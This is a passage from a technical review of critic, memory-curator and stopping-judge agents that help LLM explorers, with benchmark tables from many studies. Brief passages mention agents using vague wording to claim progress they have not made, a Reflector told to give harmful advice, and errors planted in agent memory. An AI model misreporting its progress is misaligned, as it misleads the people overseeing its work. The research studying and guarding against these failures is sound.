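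HumanEval also leaves little room for a critic to help. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) reports that Qwen3-Coder-480B scored 96.95% with the best of several prompting methods and no second agent. That is higher than the best result of either PairCoder alone. Only five problems remained unsolved, so a critic that fixed them all could add only about three points, and it would lose that gain if it also broke one in 30 of the correct programs.

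In a large codebase, a coding agent may have to read and edit many files before it has anything to test. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) describes a critic for this situation that advises the agent on strategy while it works.

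## The critic as keeper of the memory

A critic that advises an explorer partway through a long task needs information about what the explorer has already found and tried. Many designs move this information into a separate working record and make a second agent responsible for it, even though all of it passes through the explorer's context at some point.

### Why the explorer loses track

When a trajectory outgrows the context window, the harness has to cut the oldest part or replace it with a summary. Either can remove a requirement or a record of a failed attempt that still matters. An agent can also stop acting on information that is still in its context. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this behavioral state decay. For example, an agent notes a requirement early on and later breaks it while fixing an unrelated bug, or retries a failed command with a trivial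 change.

Keeping the whole history in the prompt can make a model less accurate. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the 30 questions of a mathematics exam one after another. Each model solved 11 without any history. With all earlier questions and answers in the prompt, GPT-4o solved 4 and Claude solved 8. With short notes that a curator maintained, GPT-4o solved up to 12 and Claude up to 15.

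A summary, by contrast, can discard too much. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which a model rewrote its accumulated notes after every task. At step 60 the notes had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model compressed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes.

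An explorer may also write down its own guesses as facts. In the online shop example, it would have written "36 fails" after the crashed test, and then taken the note as confirmation of what it already believed.

### What the record contains

A useful record separates what the agents know from what they suspect and gives the source of each entry. After the crash, the shop record might look like this.

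| Kind of entry | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Totals are right after change 24 | Test ran and passed |
| Open question | Are totals right after change 36? | Test crashed before checking them |
| Dead end | Testing change 36 without the missing package | Error message from the crash |

The memory bank that Wu and colleagues built at Meta has a similar structure. One part holds stable facts, such as requirements and file paths, and another holds attempts and their outcomes. In a third part, a status field hidden from the explorer, the memory agent tracks progress and unresolved risks. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a system for mathematical research that uses a stricter form, a ledger with four fixed fields for each task (identifier, description, owner and status). Software checks that the fields are complete. This makes it harder for an agent to use vague wording to claim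 progress it hasn't made.

The rules for writing to the memory bank matter as much as its format. In the Meta design, only the memory agent can write to the bank, and only through four operations: save a fact, save an attempt, update the status or delete an entry. It cannot rewrite the whole bank, so it cannot collapse it into a short summary in one step.

The explorer may get back the whole record, the entries it asks for, or entries chosen for it. The Meta memory agent runs at the first step and then at fixed intervals. Each time, it either adds one short reminder to the explorer's next call or adds nothing. *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (Zhuang, Liu and Ren, 2026) proposes a mechanical alternative called Hooks. When the system saves an entry such as "run unit tests before deploying this project", a language model also writes a small function that recognises deployment commands. If the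 explorer later proposes one, the function delivers the entry before the command runs.

### How a wrong entry spreads

If the shop record wrongly lists a crashed test as "36 fails", every passing test that the explorer correctly adds afterwards seems to confirm that change 36 is the culprit. A critic that reads only the record cannot trace the false entry back to the crash unless the entry includes its source.

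*MemDoctor* (2026) measured this effect by planting errors in an agent's memory of a dialogue. Altered values raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points compared with harmless edits, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. By the end of the dialogue, 80% of the altered values were still in memory. When the model had to look for the fault without feedback, it found nothing wrong in two thirds of these cases. The test used one model and only 20 scenes, but it shows how an agent can mistake a false entry for good evidence.

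Filters that keep only relevant and new entries do not help much against false notes. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) gives the example of a note that Alice graduated in 2015 when the source says 2012. The false date is as relevant and as new as the true one, so only comparing the note with its source can catch it. Errors can also arise when an agent merges correct notes. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), a customer returns defective headphones and asks about a refund, but the summary says the customer wants to keep them and receive a replacement. The agent may then open the wrong support ticket.

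Deleting a wrong entry does not always remove the error from memory. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty rule shapes a later run, which the agent then summarises into a new rule with the same fault. It proposes keeping the original trajectories, writing new rules for each task and discarding them afterwards.

Early errors may matter most. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), an agent repeatedly retrieved a few records from its memory, answered a question and added one new record. In some runs, 99% of the records ended up false without any attack on the memory. Other runs that started with the same share of false records moved toward true ones instead, and the first few steps determined which way a run went. If real tasks behave like this, a critic that checks the first entries carefully will do more good than one that cleans up later.

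Deleting a bad entry is often not enough. *StateWise* (2026) tested agents on 150 cases with a correct, a corrupted or a missing record. Removing the corrupted record reduced the harm, but performance stayed much closer to the level with a corrupted record than to the level with a correct one, because the agent lacked the information it needed. The critic therefore has to find the right value or, as in the shop example, mark the question as open and have the explorer run the test again.

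Designers can also limit how agents use stored records. In *StructAgent* (2026), memory is advisory, and no entry is enough on its own to confirm that the task is done.

### Who writes, and when

In Magentic-One, a Microsoft system from 2024, a lead agent called the Orchestrator keeps the record and directs four others that browse, read files, write code and run it. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, gave it two ledgers. The task ledger lists verified facts, facts to look up, facts to derive and educated guesses, followed by a plan. The progress ledger is new at every step, when the Orchestrator answers five questions:

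- Is the task complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent do?

If the team has been stuck for more than two steps, the Orchestrator works out what went wrong, updates the facts and guesses, and writes a new plan. All agents then clear their contexts, so the next attempt depends heavily on what the Orchestrator wrote down.

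Without the ledgers, performance on the GAIA benchmark of assistant tasks dropped by 31%. This is weak evidence for the value of memory, because the simpler Orchestrator in that test also could not plan, detect loops or give explicit instructions.

Dynamic Cheatsheet better isolates the effect of memory. One call to a model solves a problem, and a second call to the same model, the curator, decides what to keep for the next problem. The curator has no answer key. Suzgun and colleagues compared this system with a version that had the same instructions but an empty memory, and with a system that pasted in similar past answers unedited. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

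| Model and test | Plain prompt | New instructions, empty memory | Past answers, unedited | Curated notes | Curated notes with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIME mathematics 2020–24 | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.1 | 38.4 | 40.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPQA science questions | 59.6 | 60.1 | 63.6 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4o, Game of 24 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro engineering | 53.2 | 51.6 | 48.8 | 44.0 | 51.2 |

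Most of Claude's rise from 6.7% to 40.6% on the mathematics questions came from the new instructions, which added 23 of the 34 points. Unedited past answers added nine more, and the curator's work added 1.5, or two questions out of 133. The curator's work helped much more on the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. GPT-4o found a short program that solves such puzzles, the curator saved it, and the model reused it almost every time. Curated notes are most valuable when one discovery solves many later problems. They lowered GPT-4o's score on the engineering questions.

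The curator also sometimes wrote "Previous content [...] preserved" in place of the notes it was supposed to copy, so the memory lost some detail. GPT-4o-mini solved too few problems to fill the memory with good examples, and on the 2024 exam it did worse with the curated notes than with a plain prompt.

Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) splits the work further, into three roles that all use the same model. A Generator attempts the task, a Reflector draws lessons from the attempt, and a Curator turns the lessons into short numbered entries. Ordinary code then merges these entries into the notes, so no model has to copy out the existing notes.

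On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, the average score without notes was 42.4%. Notes alone raised it to 55.1%, adding a separate Reflector raised it to 56.8%, and making repeated passes over the training tasks raised it to 59.4%. The Reflector contributed 1.7 points of the 17-point gain. How the notes were edited mattered far more. On the normal part of the test, the agent scored 53.3% without notes, 56.9% when the model rewrote the notes as a whole, and 70.3% when it added and changed individual entries.

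The quality of the notes depended on the feedback behind them. On a task of labelling financial terms, the score was 70.7% without notes. ACE raised the score to 76.7% when the Reflector could see the correct answers as it worked, but lowered it to 67.3% when the Reflector could not. Zhang and colleagues also tested a Reflector told to give harmful advice. The score fell to 66.7% when it did so at every step, but was still 76.1% when it did so at every fifth step.

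This tolerance seems to conflict with the damage that single errors cause in MemDoctor. The results probably differ because ACE's notes contain many pieces of general advice and the model can do without any one of them, whereas an entry in the record of a single run may be the only evidence for a fact.

*PyRUA-Dex* (Ruan, Lv and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that writes programs for two-handed robots and has an agent whose only job is to curate a shared memory. Eight explorers work on the same task in parallel, each with its own arrangement of objects. Every finished attempt goes into the memory, with the stages it reached and the code that reached them. Each explorer sees new additions to the memory in the reply to its next tool call.

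The design has a good safeguard against recording guesses as facts. An explorer can rewind the simulator and retry a stage, so one success is weak evidence that a method is reliable. Entries in the shared memory therefore record that a method exists but never how often it works. The system measures reliability separately by running each program on eight new arrangements without the explorer. A separate agent then writes a library that gives the success rate for each stage and lists what remains unsolved.

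PyRUA-Dex beat every trained policy on its main benchmark, with a success rate of 60.6%. But Ruan and colleagues did not test it without the curator or the shared memory, so the curator's contribution is unknown. Their main ablation instead removes a later stage in which a single agent improves the program, and that stage accounts for 16 of the 60.6 percentage points.

### Memory against control in ScienceWorld

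dos Santos and Oliveira (2026), in *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents*, tested memory and intervention separately in the same system. They used ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation in which an agent carries out elementary science tasks. Their starting point was SwiftSage, which pairs a small, fast model that proposes actions (Swift) with a slower one that makes plans when needed (Sage).

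The memory module saves a short record after a success, a partial success or an instructive failure. It retrieves similar records when Swift cannot produce a valid action or when Sage makes a plan. The control module checks each action against the list of valid ones before it runs, and repairs or drops invalid actions. It also checks for signs that the agent is stuck, such as repeated actions with no effect. If the agent is stuck, the module can call a critic, at most three times per episode, for up to five corrective actions each time.

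The study covered 30 tasks, with up to 271 episodes per configuration. The score gives partial credit. The last three columns group tasks by the length of a correct solution.

| Configuration | Score | Tasks completed | Short tasks | Medium tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiftSage alone | 51.7 | 24.0% | 57.7 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| With memory | 53.8 | 26.9% | 66.4 | 47.2 | 47.8 |
| With control | 64.3 | 41.3% | 81.5 | 48.4 | 61.6 |
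| With both | 64.6 | 43.2% | 80.1 | 49.7 | 61.7 |

Memory alone raised the score by two points overall but lowered it by three on long tasks, where it should have been most useful. An agent that keeps attempting impossible actions gains little from remembering past ones. Control alone raised the score by almost 13 points. Adding memory to control raised the score by only 0.3 points more, though it also raised the completion rate by about two points.

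Memory did help in one case, on long tasks. When dos Santos and Oliveira stopped giving memories to Swift in the full system, the score on those tasks fell from 61.7 to 56.4. But the score on medium tasks rose from 49.7 to 53.9, so even with control in place, the effect of memory depended on the task. The memory also had the advantage of being filled during 60 practice episodes before the test. With a less well-filled memory, the score was 51.5, about the same as with none.

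Per episode, the control module dropped about 20 actions, mainly because they were not on the list of valid actions, and made effective use of the critic only 1.35 times. This suggests that checking actions against this list produced most of the gain, although no configuration had the check without the critic. Many real environments have no such list.

Raising the limit on critic calls from three to six reduced the score from 64.3 to 53.0, erasing nearly all of the gain. Dos Santos and Oliveira conclude that too much intervention disrupts runs that were going well. That may be right, but the drop is suspiciously large. On short tasks the critic made 0.67 effective calls per episode, so at most about 22% of episodes can have reached the original limit of three. To explain the 19-point drop on short tasks, those episodes would have had to lose about 84 points out of 100 on average. Unless many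 calls did not count as effective, something besides the extra calls must have contributed. The results also have no error bars.

The study used small models, with a planner and critic of 7 billion parameters. Its memory also carried lessons from one episode to the next, like the notes in Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE. None of these three tests shows how much an explorer gains from a record of its current run.

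### Could one agent keep its own notes?

A direct test would give an explorer and a critic the same model, the same record and the same rules for entries, and change only which agent writes the entries. No published experiment appears to have done this, but several come close.

*Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents that organise their memory, one of them in markdown files, with an agent that only retrieves past text. The organised memories did worse on small problems and better as the problems grew. This supports keeping structured notes on long tasks, whoever writes them. The ACE results support this too. Adding entries one at a time raised ACE's score far more than adding a Reflector did, and a single agent could follow the same editing rule.

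Zhuang and colleagues point out that an explorer that manages its own memory loses time, because it must stop to decide what to look up and then wait for the result. If each lookup takes eight seconds, 40 of them add more than five minutes to a run. They therefore tested a separate agent, Foresight, that predicts what the explorer will need and fetches it while the explorer works. Foresight scored 44.3% on the MCP-Persona benchmark, against 41.2% for Hooks, which uses stored conditions to trigger reminders. The separate agent has a small advantage here, but the two methods also differ in when they deliver information and in whether the explorer has to ask for it.

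The Meta experiment provides the best evidence on whether keeping a record of a single run helps. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 55.0% to 61.8% on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. Part of this gain may come from the stronger model's judgment rather than the record. When Opus 4.6 filled both roles, the gains were only 2.4 and 2.5 points, but this could also be because a stronger explorer leaves fewer failures to prevent.

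Wu and colleagues found that occasional reminders worked better than showing the explorer the whole bank, sending a reminder every time, or giving general advice without the bank. But the alternatives they list do not include an explorer that writes the bank itself. If Opus 4.6 could get some of the benefit from its own notes file, the second agent would account for less than the full two and a half points.

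## Deciding when enough information has been gathered

A working record shows what an explorer has found, but not whether that is enough to answer. An agent stops too early if it answers when it could still find evidence that would change the answer. It searches needlessly if further steps cannot improve the answer. In the online shop example, an explorer that blamed change 41 without first undoing it would risk stopping too early, and one that kept testing after the undo had fixed the totals would be wasting steps.

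Extra searching can also make an answer worse. *Knowing You Don't Know* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answers correctly after two rounds of searching but wrongly after a third, because the new documents distract it. The paper calls this over-retrieval, and calls stopping too early over-confidence.

### Why the explorer may misjudge

Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus (2026), in *The Context Gathering Decision Process*, suspect that training teaches models to answer as soon as something plausible turns up. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. After reinforcement learning on tasks, Qwen3-4B explored less when it had no task to do, and the share of checkpoints it reached fell from 28.5% to 18.8%.

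An explorer also has trouble telling whether information is absent or just not found yet, because it usually doesn't track how much it has searched. In one of Kausik and colleagues' runs, the agent was asked who performed at a concert for Melanie's daughter's birthday. It searched the conversation once, did not find the name and declared the question unanswerable.

Thinking longer does not necessarily help. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), five models had to divide a limited number of noisy measurements between new candidates and promising old ones. Three re-tested old candidates so often that they tried too few new ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested too little. It sometimes wrote over 16,000 tokens of reasoning before a single round of measurements, yet in 78% of its runs on one type of task, it based its final choice on one measurement. The final answer always looks reasonable, so a reviewer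 who sees only the answer would miss both mistakes.

### When another step is worth its cost

Let *V* be the value of a right answer, *p* the chance of being right if the agent answers now, *p′* the chance it can expect after one more step, and *c* the cost of that step. The agent should take the step if

*V* × (*p′* − *p*) > *c*.

Suppose an agent gains 1 point for a right answer and loses 0.03 points for each search. If the next search is expected to raise the chance of a right answer from 0.70 to 0.78, it adds 0.08 points on average, which is more than 0.03, so the agent should continue. If a later search is expected to raise the chance only from 0.80 to 0.81, it adds 0.01 points and the agent should stop. If a right answer earned 10 points instead, that later search would add 0.10 points and the agent should continue.

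The rule depends on the expected improvement, not on how good the answer already is. An agent whose chance of being right would rise only from 0.30 to 0.31 with more searching should also stop, and probably admit that it doesn't know. Having enough information is therefore different from having no reason to search further.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can stop too early. Suppose opening an index page raises the chance from 0.70 to 0.71, and opening the document it links to would then raise it to 0.85. The rule rejects the first click, even though the two clicks together gain 0.15 for a penalty of 0.06. The agent should compare whole sequences of steps, but it doesn't know the probabilities for even a single step, so real systems have to use something they can measure or a model's judgment instead.

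### Search as a decision about hidden information

Kausik and colleagues build the same trade-off into a formal model of search, the Context Gathering Decision Process. It is a type of partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to describe choices by an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. It has these parts:

- a task *q*, such as a question about a codebase
- a hidden state *c*, which is everything the agent could search but cannot read at once
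- actions, which are either tool calls or a final answer
- an observation function *F*, so that action *a* returns the text *F*(*a*, *c*)
- a cost for each tool call
- a success score of 1 or 0 for the final answer

The best policy maximises the expected value of

Success − λ × (total cost of the tool calls),

where λ converts tokens or seconds into the same units as success. The stopping rule above applies this objective to one more step.

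Since the state is hidden, the agent has to act on a belief about it. An ideal agent would assign a probability to every possible state. A language model has only text to represent its belief. Kausik and colleagues describe the model as roughly picking one plausible hypothesis, acting on it, and revising it after seeing the result. In a standard harness, the belief is just the growing history.

One of two proposed changes to the harness replaces the history with a short belief state, a list of confirmed facts and open questions. After each tool call, a separate model call updates the belief state, and the harness discards the raw result. When the belief state exceeds ten items, another call cuts it to about six.

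The other change is an exhaustion gate, which uses no model. It measures how many words each search query shares with recent ones and what share of the returned passages is new. In the best setting, the gate ends the search after two consecutive rounds with word overlap of at least 0.6 and no more than 30% new passages. The agent must then answer from what it has.

Kausik and colleagues tested both changes with GPT-4o-mini in ReAct and three other existing harnesses. IRCoT adds search results to one long chain of reasoning, for up to ten rounds. MemGPT lets the model edit its own memory, and Iter-RetGen always searches four times. The questions concerned long conversations (LoCoMo), code repositories (SWE-QA-Pro), and facts that the agent must combine from several Wikipedia passages (MuSiQue).

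The belief state helped most on MuSiQue. ReAct scored 29.6% with its full history, 12.2% when the harness wiped the history after every step, and 36.8% when the belief state replaced it. IRCoT rose from 14.4% to 25.9%. On the other two datasets, the change from the original harness ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 7.3. These belief states were written in free text, which beat a fixed set of fields in 10 of 12 comparisons. The fixed fields tended to fill with remarks that there was no evidence, even for questions that had an answer.

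The gate's results varied much more between harnesses. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, followed by the share of tokens saved. A negative saving means the gate increased token use.

| Harness with its own memory | LoCoMo | MuSiQue | SWE-QA-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRCoT | +3.3, 13% | +5.7, 9% | +16.2, 39% |
| ReAct | +0.2, −2% | +0.8, −2% | +2.3, −3% |
| MemGPT | −0.1, 6% | +1.8, 31% | +2.2, 45% |
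| Iter-RetGen | −5.2, −8% | −2.6, −1% | −0.7, 0% |

Kausik and colleagues report an average gain of 6.9 points on SWE-QA-Pro for the first three harnesses, but more than three quarters of it comes from IRCoT. The Iter-RetGen results also raise doubts about what caused the gains. In that harness, the gate acted only on the fourth and last search, so it could not prevent any searching, yet accuracy on LoCoMo fell by 5.2 points. This is presumably because a separate call writes the final answer once the gate has acted. That call may also explain part of IRCoT's 16-point gain.

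Stopping a search early is safe only if the agent has kept what it found. When the harness wiped MemGPT's memory after every step, the gate lowered its MuSiQue score by nine points. The gate also doesn't help when an explorer answers too soon, because it can end a search but cannot prolong one.

### How often agents stop early or go in circles

Kausik and colleagues also counted premature stops and loops in the original harnesses. A stop counted as premature if the agent gave a wrong answer after only one or two rounds without enough evidence. A run counted as looping if the word overlap between one query and the next exceeded 0.5 at least twice in a row. The figures below are shares of all questions.

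| Harness | LoCoMo: premature / looping | MuSiQue: premature / looping | SWE-QA-Pro: premature / looping |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRCoT | 5% / 19% | 15% / 23% | 6% / 76% |
| ReAct | 1% / 5% | 1% / 29% | 0% / 20% |
| MemGPT | 11% / 2% | 12% / 35% | 1% / 27% |

Looping was more common than premature answers in eight of the nine cases, and the gate helped most where looping was most common. But the definitions exaggerate the difference, because a wrong answer after three rounds does not count as premature, while a looping run counts even if its answer is right.

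An agent can also make both errors in one run. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models had to find the highest point of a hidden landscape with a limited number of queries. They often settled early on a local peak and spent most of their remaining queries around it. Simple programs that first explored and then exploited did better. *Aegis* (2025) found that failing to gather critical information accounted for 27% to 30% of all agent failures with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3.

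Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, measure aimless searching without assuming that any one strategy is best. Their agent moves through a grid, seeing only which neighbouring cells it can enter, and has to find and complete tasks in the right order. A move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful destination, such as an unvisited cell or a task that is ready to complete. An agent could still wander between several destinations forever, so the metric adds a staleness score,

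*S* = *c* + *e* + *n*.

Here *c* is the number of loops the agent has closed since it last made progress, *e* is the number of trips along the same path beyond the second, and *n* is the number of visits to the same cell beyond the second. The first two trips or visits aren't counted, so an agent can enter a dead end and come back out without a penalty. When there are several destinations, a move that raises *S* without making progress is also an error.

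Across 13 models, the rate of exploration errors strongly predicted success (R² = 0.947, using the logarithm of the error rate), while errors in using what the agent had already found barely predicted it (R² = 0.006). This partly follows from the design, since an agent cannot complete a task it has never found. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal every time.

Park and colleagues then used ordinary code to give two weaker models a summary at every step, listing visited cells, reachable unvisited cells and tasks ready to complete. GPT-4.1's successes rose from 17 to 25 out of 27 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 14 to 24. Their exploration error rates fell by more than 80%. The summary contained nothing the models had not already seen, which means that much of their wandering was a memory problem, and fixing it did not require a second agent. Few real tasks offer such a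 complete list of unexplored places, though. The agent is also told when it has reached the goal, so this test cannot measure premature stopping.

### Judges that rule on sufficiency

Some systems have a separate judge decide whether the evidence is enough, much as Magentic-One uses a progress ledger to check at every step whether the task is complete. The judge needs a definition of "enough". *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient for a question if it supports a plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

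A judge can apply this definition without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. But a text can be sufficient and still wrong. If the shop record falsely listed "36 fails" next to "35 works", the record would be sufficient to conclude, wrongly, that change 36 was to blame. A sufficiency judge therefore depends on whoever checks that the entries are true.

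Sufficiency alone is also a poor guide to when a model should answer. When the text was insufficient, leading models still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time, but otherwise they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency rating with the model's own confidence to decide when it should decline, which raised the share of correct answers among those it gave by 2% to 10%. Their system declines where an explorer could search again, so it does not test how to decide when to stop searching.

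SIM-RAG, built by Yang and colleagues, uses its critic during the search. In each round, the explorer drafts an answer with a rationale. The critic reads the question, the retrieved documents and the draft, then accepts or rejects the draft. After a rejection, the explorer searches again, up to a set number of rounds.

To train the critic, Yang and colleagues ran the explorer on questions with known answers. The explorer drafted an answer after every search, and the harness labelled each draft "accept" if it matched the known answer and "reject" otherwise. The critic learned from these labels when this particular explorer tends to be right, so it may need retraining if the explorer or the search engine changes.

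With GPT-4 as the explorer, SIM-RAG matched the reference answer exactly on 77.5% of TriviaQA questions, compared with 60.3% for GPT-4 with a single search. Most TriviaQA questions need only one fact. On two sets that require combining facts, SIM-RAG also beat the single search, by 39.8% to 35.7% on HotpotQA and 46.1% to 28.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. A single search is a weak comparison, because the gain could come from searching more as well as from stopping at the right time. With Llama 3 as the explorer, SIM-RAG scored 34.1% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, below the 38.8% of Auto-RAG, which trains the explorer itself to decide when to search.

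The critic made many mistakes. On HotpotQA, it correctly rejected 63.9% of drafts and correctly accepted 13.6%. If these are shares of all drafts, as seems likely, it was right about 78% of the time. A critic that rejected every draft would have been right at least 63.9% of the time.

Yang and colleagues also estimated how much a perfect critic could add. On 500 HotpotQA questions, SIM-RAG scored about 30% with its smaller critic and would have scored 47.2% with a critic that knew the right answers. A better critic could therefore add at most 17 points, and a real one would add less, because the perfect critic also accepts lucky guesses. On more than half of the questions, the explorer never produced the right answer in any round, so no stopping rule could have helped.

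*Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes RAG-Gym, a framework that decides when to stop searching by ranking possible next moves. The explorer proposes several moves, each either a search query or a final answer. A trained critic scores them, and the harness carries out the one with the highest score. The run ends when that move is an answer. This method needs no absolute standard for "enough" information, but the explorer has to write several candidates at every step.

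The critic improved all three kinds of multi-step agent that Xiong and colleagues tested. On medical exam questions, it helped agents that answer in one step only a little or made them worse. A critic trained on runs by Llama-3.1-8B also raised GPT-4o-mini's score on those questions from 76.8% to 78.1%, so a critic can help an explorer it was not trained with. That gain is small, and Xiong and colleagues attribute most of their full system's improvement to better search queries. Their results do not show that the critic picks a better moment to stop.

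### Leaving the decision to the explorer

In *Nomad*, the explorer decides at every turn whether to keep, refine, revise or further validate its hypothesis, or to submit a finding. If it reaches the turn limit before submitting, the run produces nothing. A verifier checks the finding only after the explorer submits it.

In one run, the question was whether investment in health jobs could offset the effects of automation on workers. After five turns and 14 searches, the explorer submitted a finding, although it had not measured the effect on labour's share of income. The verifier gave the finding 8 out of 10 and noted this gap. The explorer's decision to stop seems reasonable, since the missing figure required new economic modelling and another search might not have found it.

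This arrangement protects against premature stopping because the verifier can send a weak finding back. It does little about aimless searching, which only the turn limit can end. Kausik and colleagues' gate protects against aimless searching but does little about premature stopping, so the two could complement each other.

### Does a separate judge stop better?

Yang and colleagues compared their trained critic, a small model with 783 million parameters, to GPT-4 prompted to judge its own drafts in a separate call. The two judges did about equally well on TriviaQA, but the trained critic was clearly better on both datasets that require combining facts. Yang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 accepted too many wrong answers. The small critic would have been a poor explorer, since a model of its type and size scored only 14.7% on HotpotQA even when trained to answer the questions. Judging a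 draft seems to be easier than writing one, at least for a model trained on thousands of labelled drafts. The comparison shows the value of that training, but not of separating the critic from the explorer, because both judges worked in separate calls.

Kausik and colleagues came closer to testing this directly by adding different gates to IRCoT on SWE-QA-Pro. In IRCoT, the explorer decides when to stop, within a limit of ten rounds.

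| Gate added to IRCoT | Change in accuracy (points) | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical check for repetition | +16.2 | 39% |
| Language model told to continue unless the search has clearly stalled | −3.3 | −159% |
| Language model given no default | −5.0 | 56% |

Both language-model judges lowered accuracy compared with leaving the decision to the explorer, and the cautious one more than doubled the cost. Since a gate can only shorten a run, most of the increase probably came from calling the judge after every round. The test used only one small, older model, in the harness that looped most, and a stronger judge might do better. The result is still evidence against assuming that any second model will stop a run at the right time.

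An explorer can also do some of this checking itself. Re²Search, Xiong and colleagues' explorer, drafts an answer, looks for claims that no document supports, and searches for information about the first one it finds. It outperformed five other designs before the researchers added a critic.

A mechanical check can detect repetition, but not whether an important question is still open. For that, Kausik and colleagues suggest giving a second model the narrower job of listing, before the explorer stops, which questions in the record remain unresolved. They have not tested this.

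## When a critic's interruption helps and when it harms

A critic can interrupt a run with a comment, a veto or a rollback. This may correct an explorer that was going wrong, or derail one that was about to succeed. Derailment may explain why doubling the limit on critic calls in the ScienceWorld experiment erased nearly all of the gain. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in three explorers.

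### Recoveries and disruptions

Vasudev and colleagues ran each task with and without a critic, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without it | A: no change | C: recovery |
| Succeeds without it | B: disruption | D: no change |

If A, B, C and D are the numbers of tasks in each cell and N is the total, then:

- *p* = (A + C)/N is the failure rate without a critic
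- *r* = C/(A + C) is the recovery rate
- *d* = B/(B + D) is the disruption rate

The critic adds C successes and removes B, so

change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*.

The critic helps only if the first term is larger than the second, so *p* must exceed *d*/(*r* + *d*). If recoveries and disruptions are equally likely, the explorer must fail more than half of its tasks when working alone for a critic to help. If disruptions are much more likely than recoveries, only an explorer that nearly always fails can benefit.

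In a pilot on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the model Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time when working alone. The recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate was 56%, so a critic helps only if the failure rate is above a threshold of 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 0.82. Qwen-3-8B's failure rate is above it, and the critic should add 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or about 4.5 percentage points, to its success rate. With the same recovery and disruption rates, the success rate of an explorer that fails only 40% of its tasks would change by 0.40 × 0.12 − 0.60 × 0.56 = −0.288, a loss of about 29 points.

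Within a single set of runs, the formula only restates the difference between two success rates. It becomes a prediction when someone applies *r* and *d* to other tasks or another explorer, as the second calculation does, and the prediction is reliable only if *r* and *d* stay the same.

### Three explorers and a small critic

Vasudev and colleagues trained the critic, a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, on 7,636 steps from earlier runs, labeling each step with the final outcome of its run. The critic reads the run and outputs the probability of failure. On tasks it had not seen in training, its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.94, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Given a random step from a failed run and another from a successful run, the critic assigns the failed run a higher probability of failure 94% of the time.

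Vasudev and colleagues tested two designs in which the harness intervened when the critic's predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.6. In one, the harness rolled back the explorer's last action and let it try again. In the other, it let the action stand and appended a message that the critic "predicts this action may lead to task failure", with a request to reconsider. They tested both designs with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones, rescaled to correct for overconfidence. The harness could intervene up to three times per task, and the explorer could take at most 15 actions.

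The full experiment used 100 HotPotQA questions, 30 GAIA tasks and 202 ALFWorld tasks, with two or three runs of each. The critic's training included no ALFWorld runs. The table gives success rates in percent, with the worst and best of the four variants for each explorer.

| Benchmark | Explorer | No critic | Worst variant | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 49.7 (−7.3) | 54.7 (−2.3) |
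| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7 (−3.6) | 70.3 (0.0) |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 34.7 (−29.3) | 38.5 (−25.5) |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 8.9 (−10.0) | 14.5 (−4.4) |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 (−11.1) | 31.1 (−3.3) |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 12.2 (−34.5) | 16.7 (−30.0) |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 6.9 (+1.1) | 8.6 (+2.8) |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 13.4 (−1.3) | 15.8 (+1.1) |
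| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 15.3 (−0.8) | 16.6 (+0.5) |

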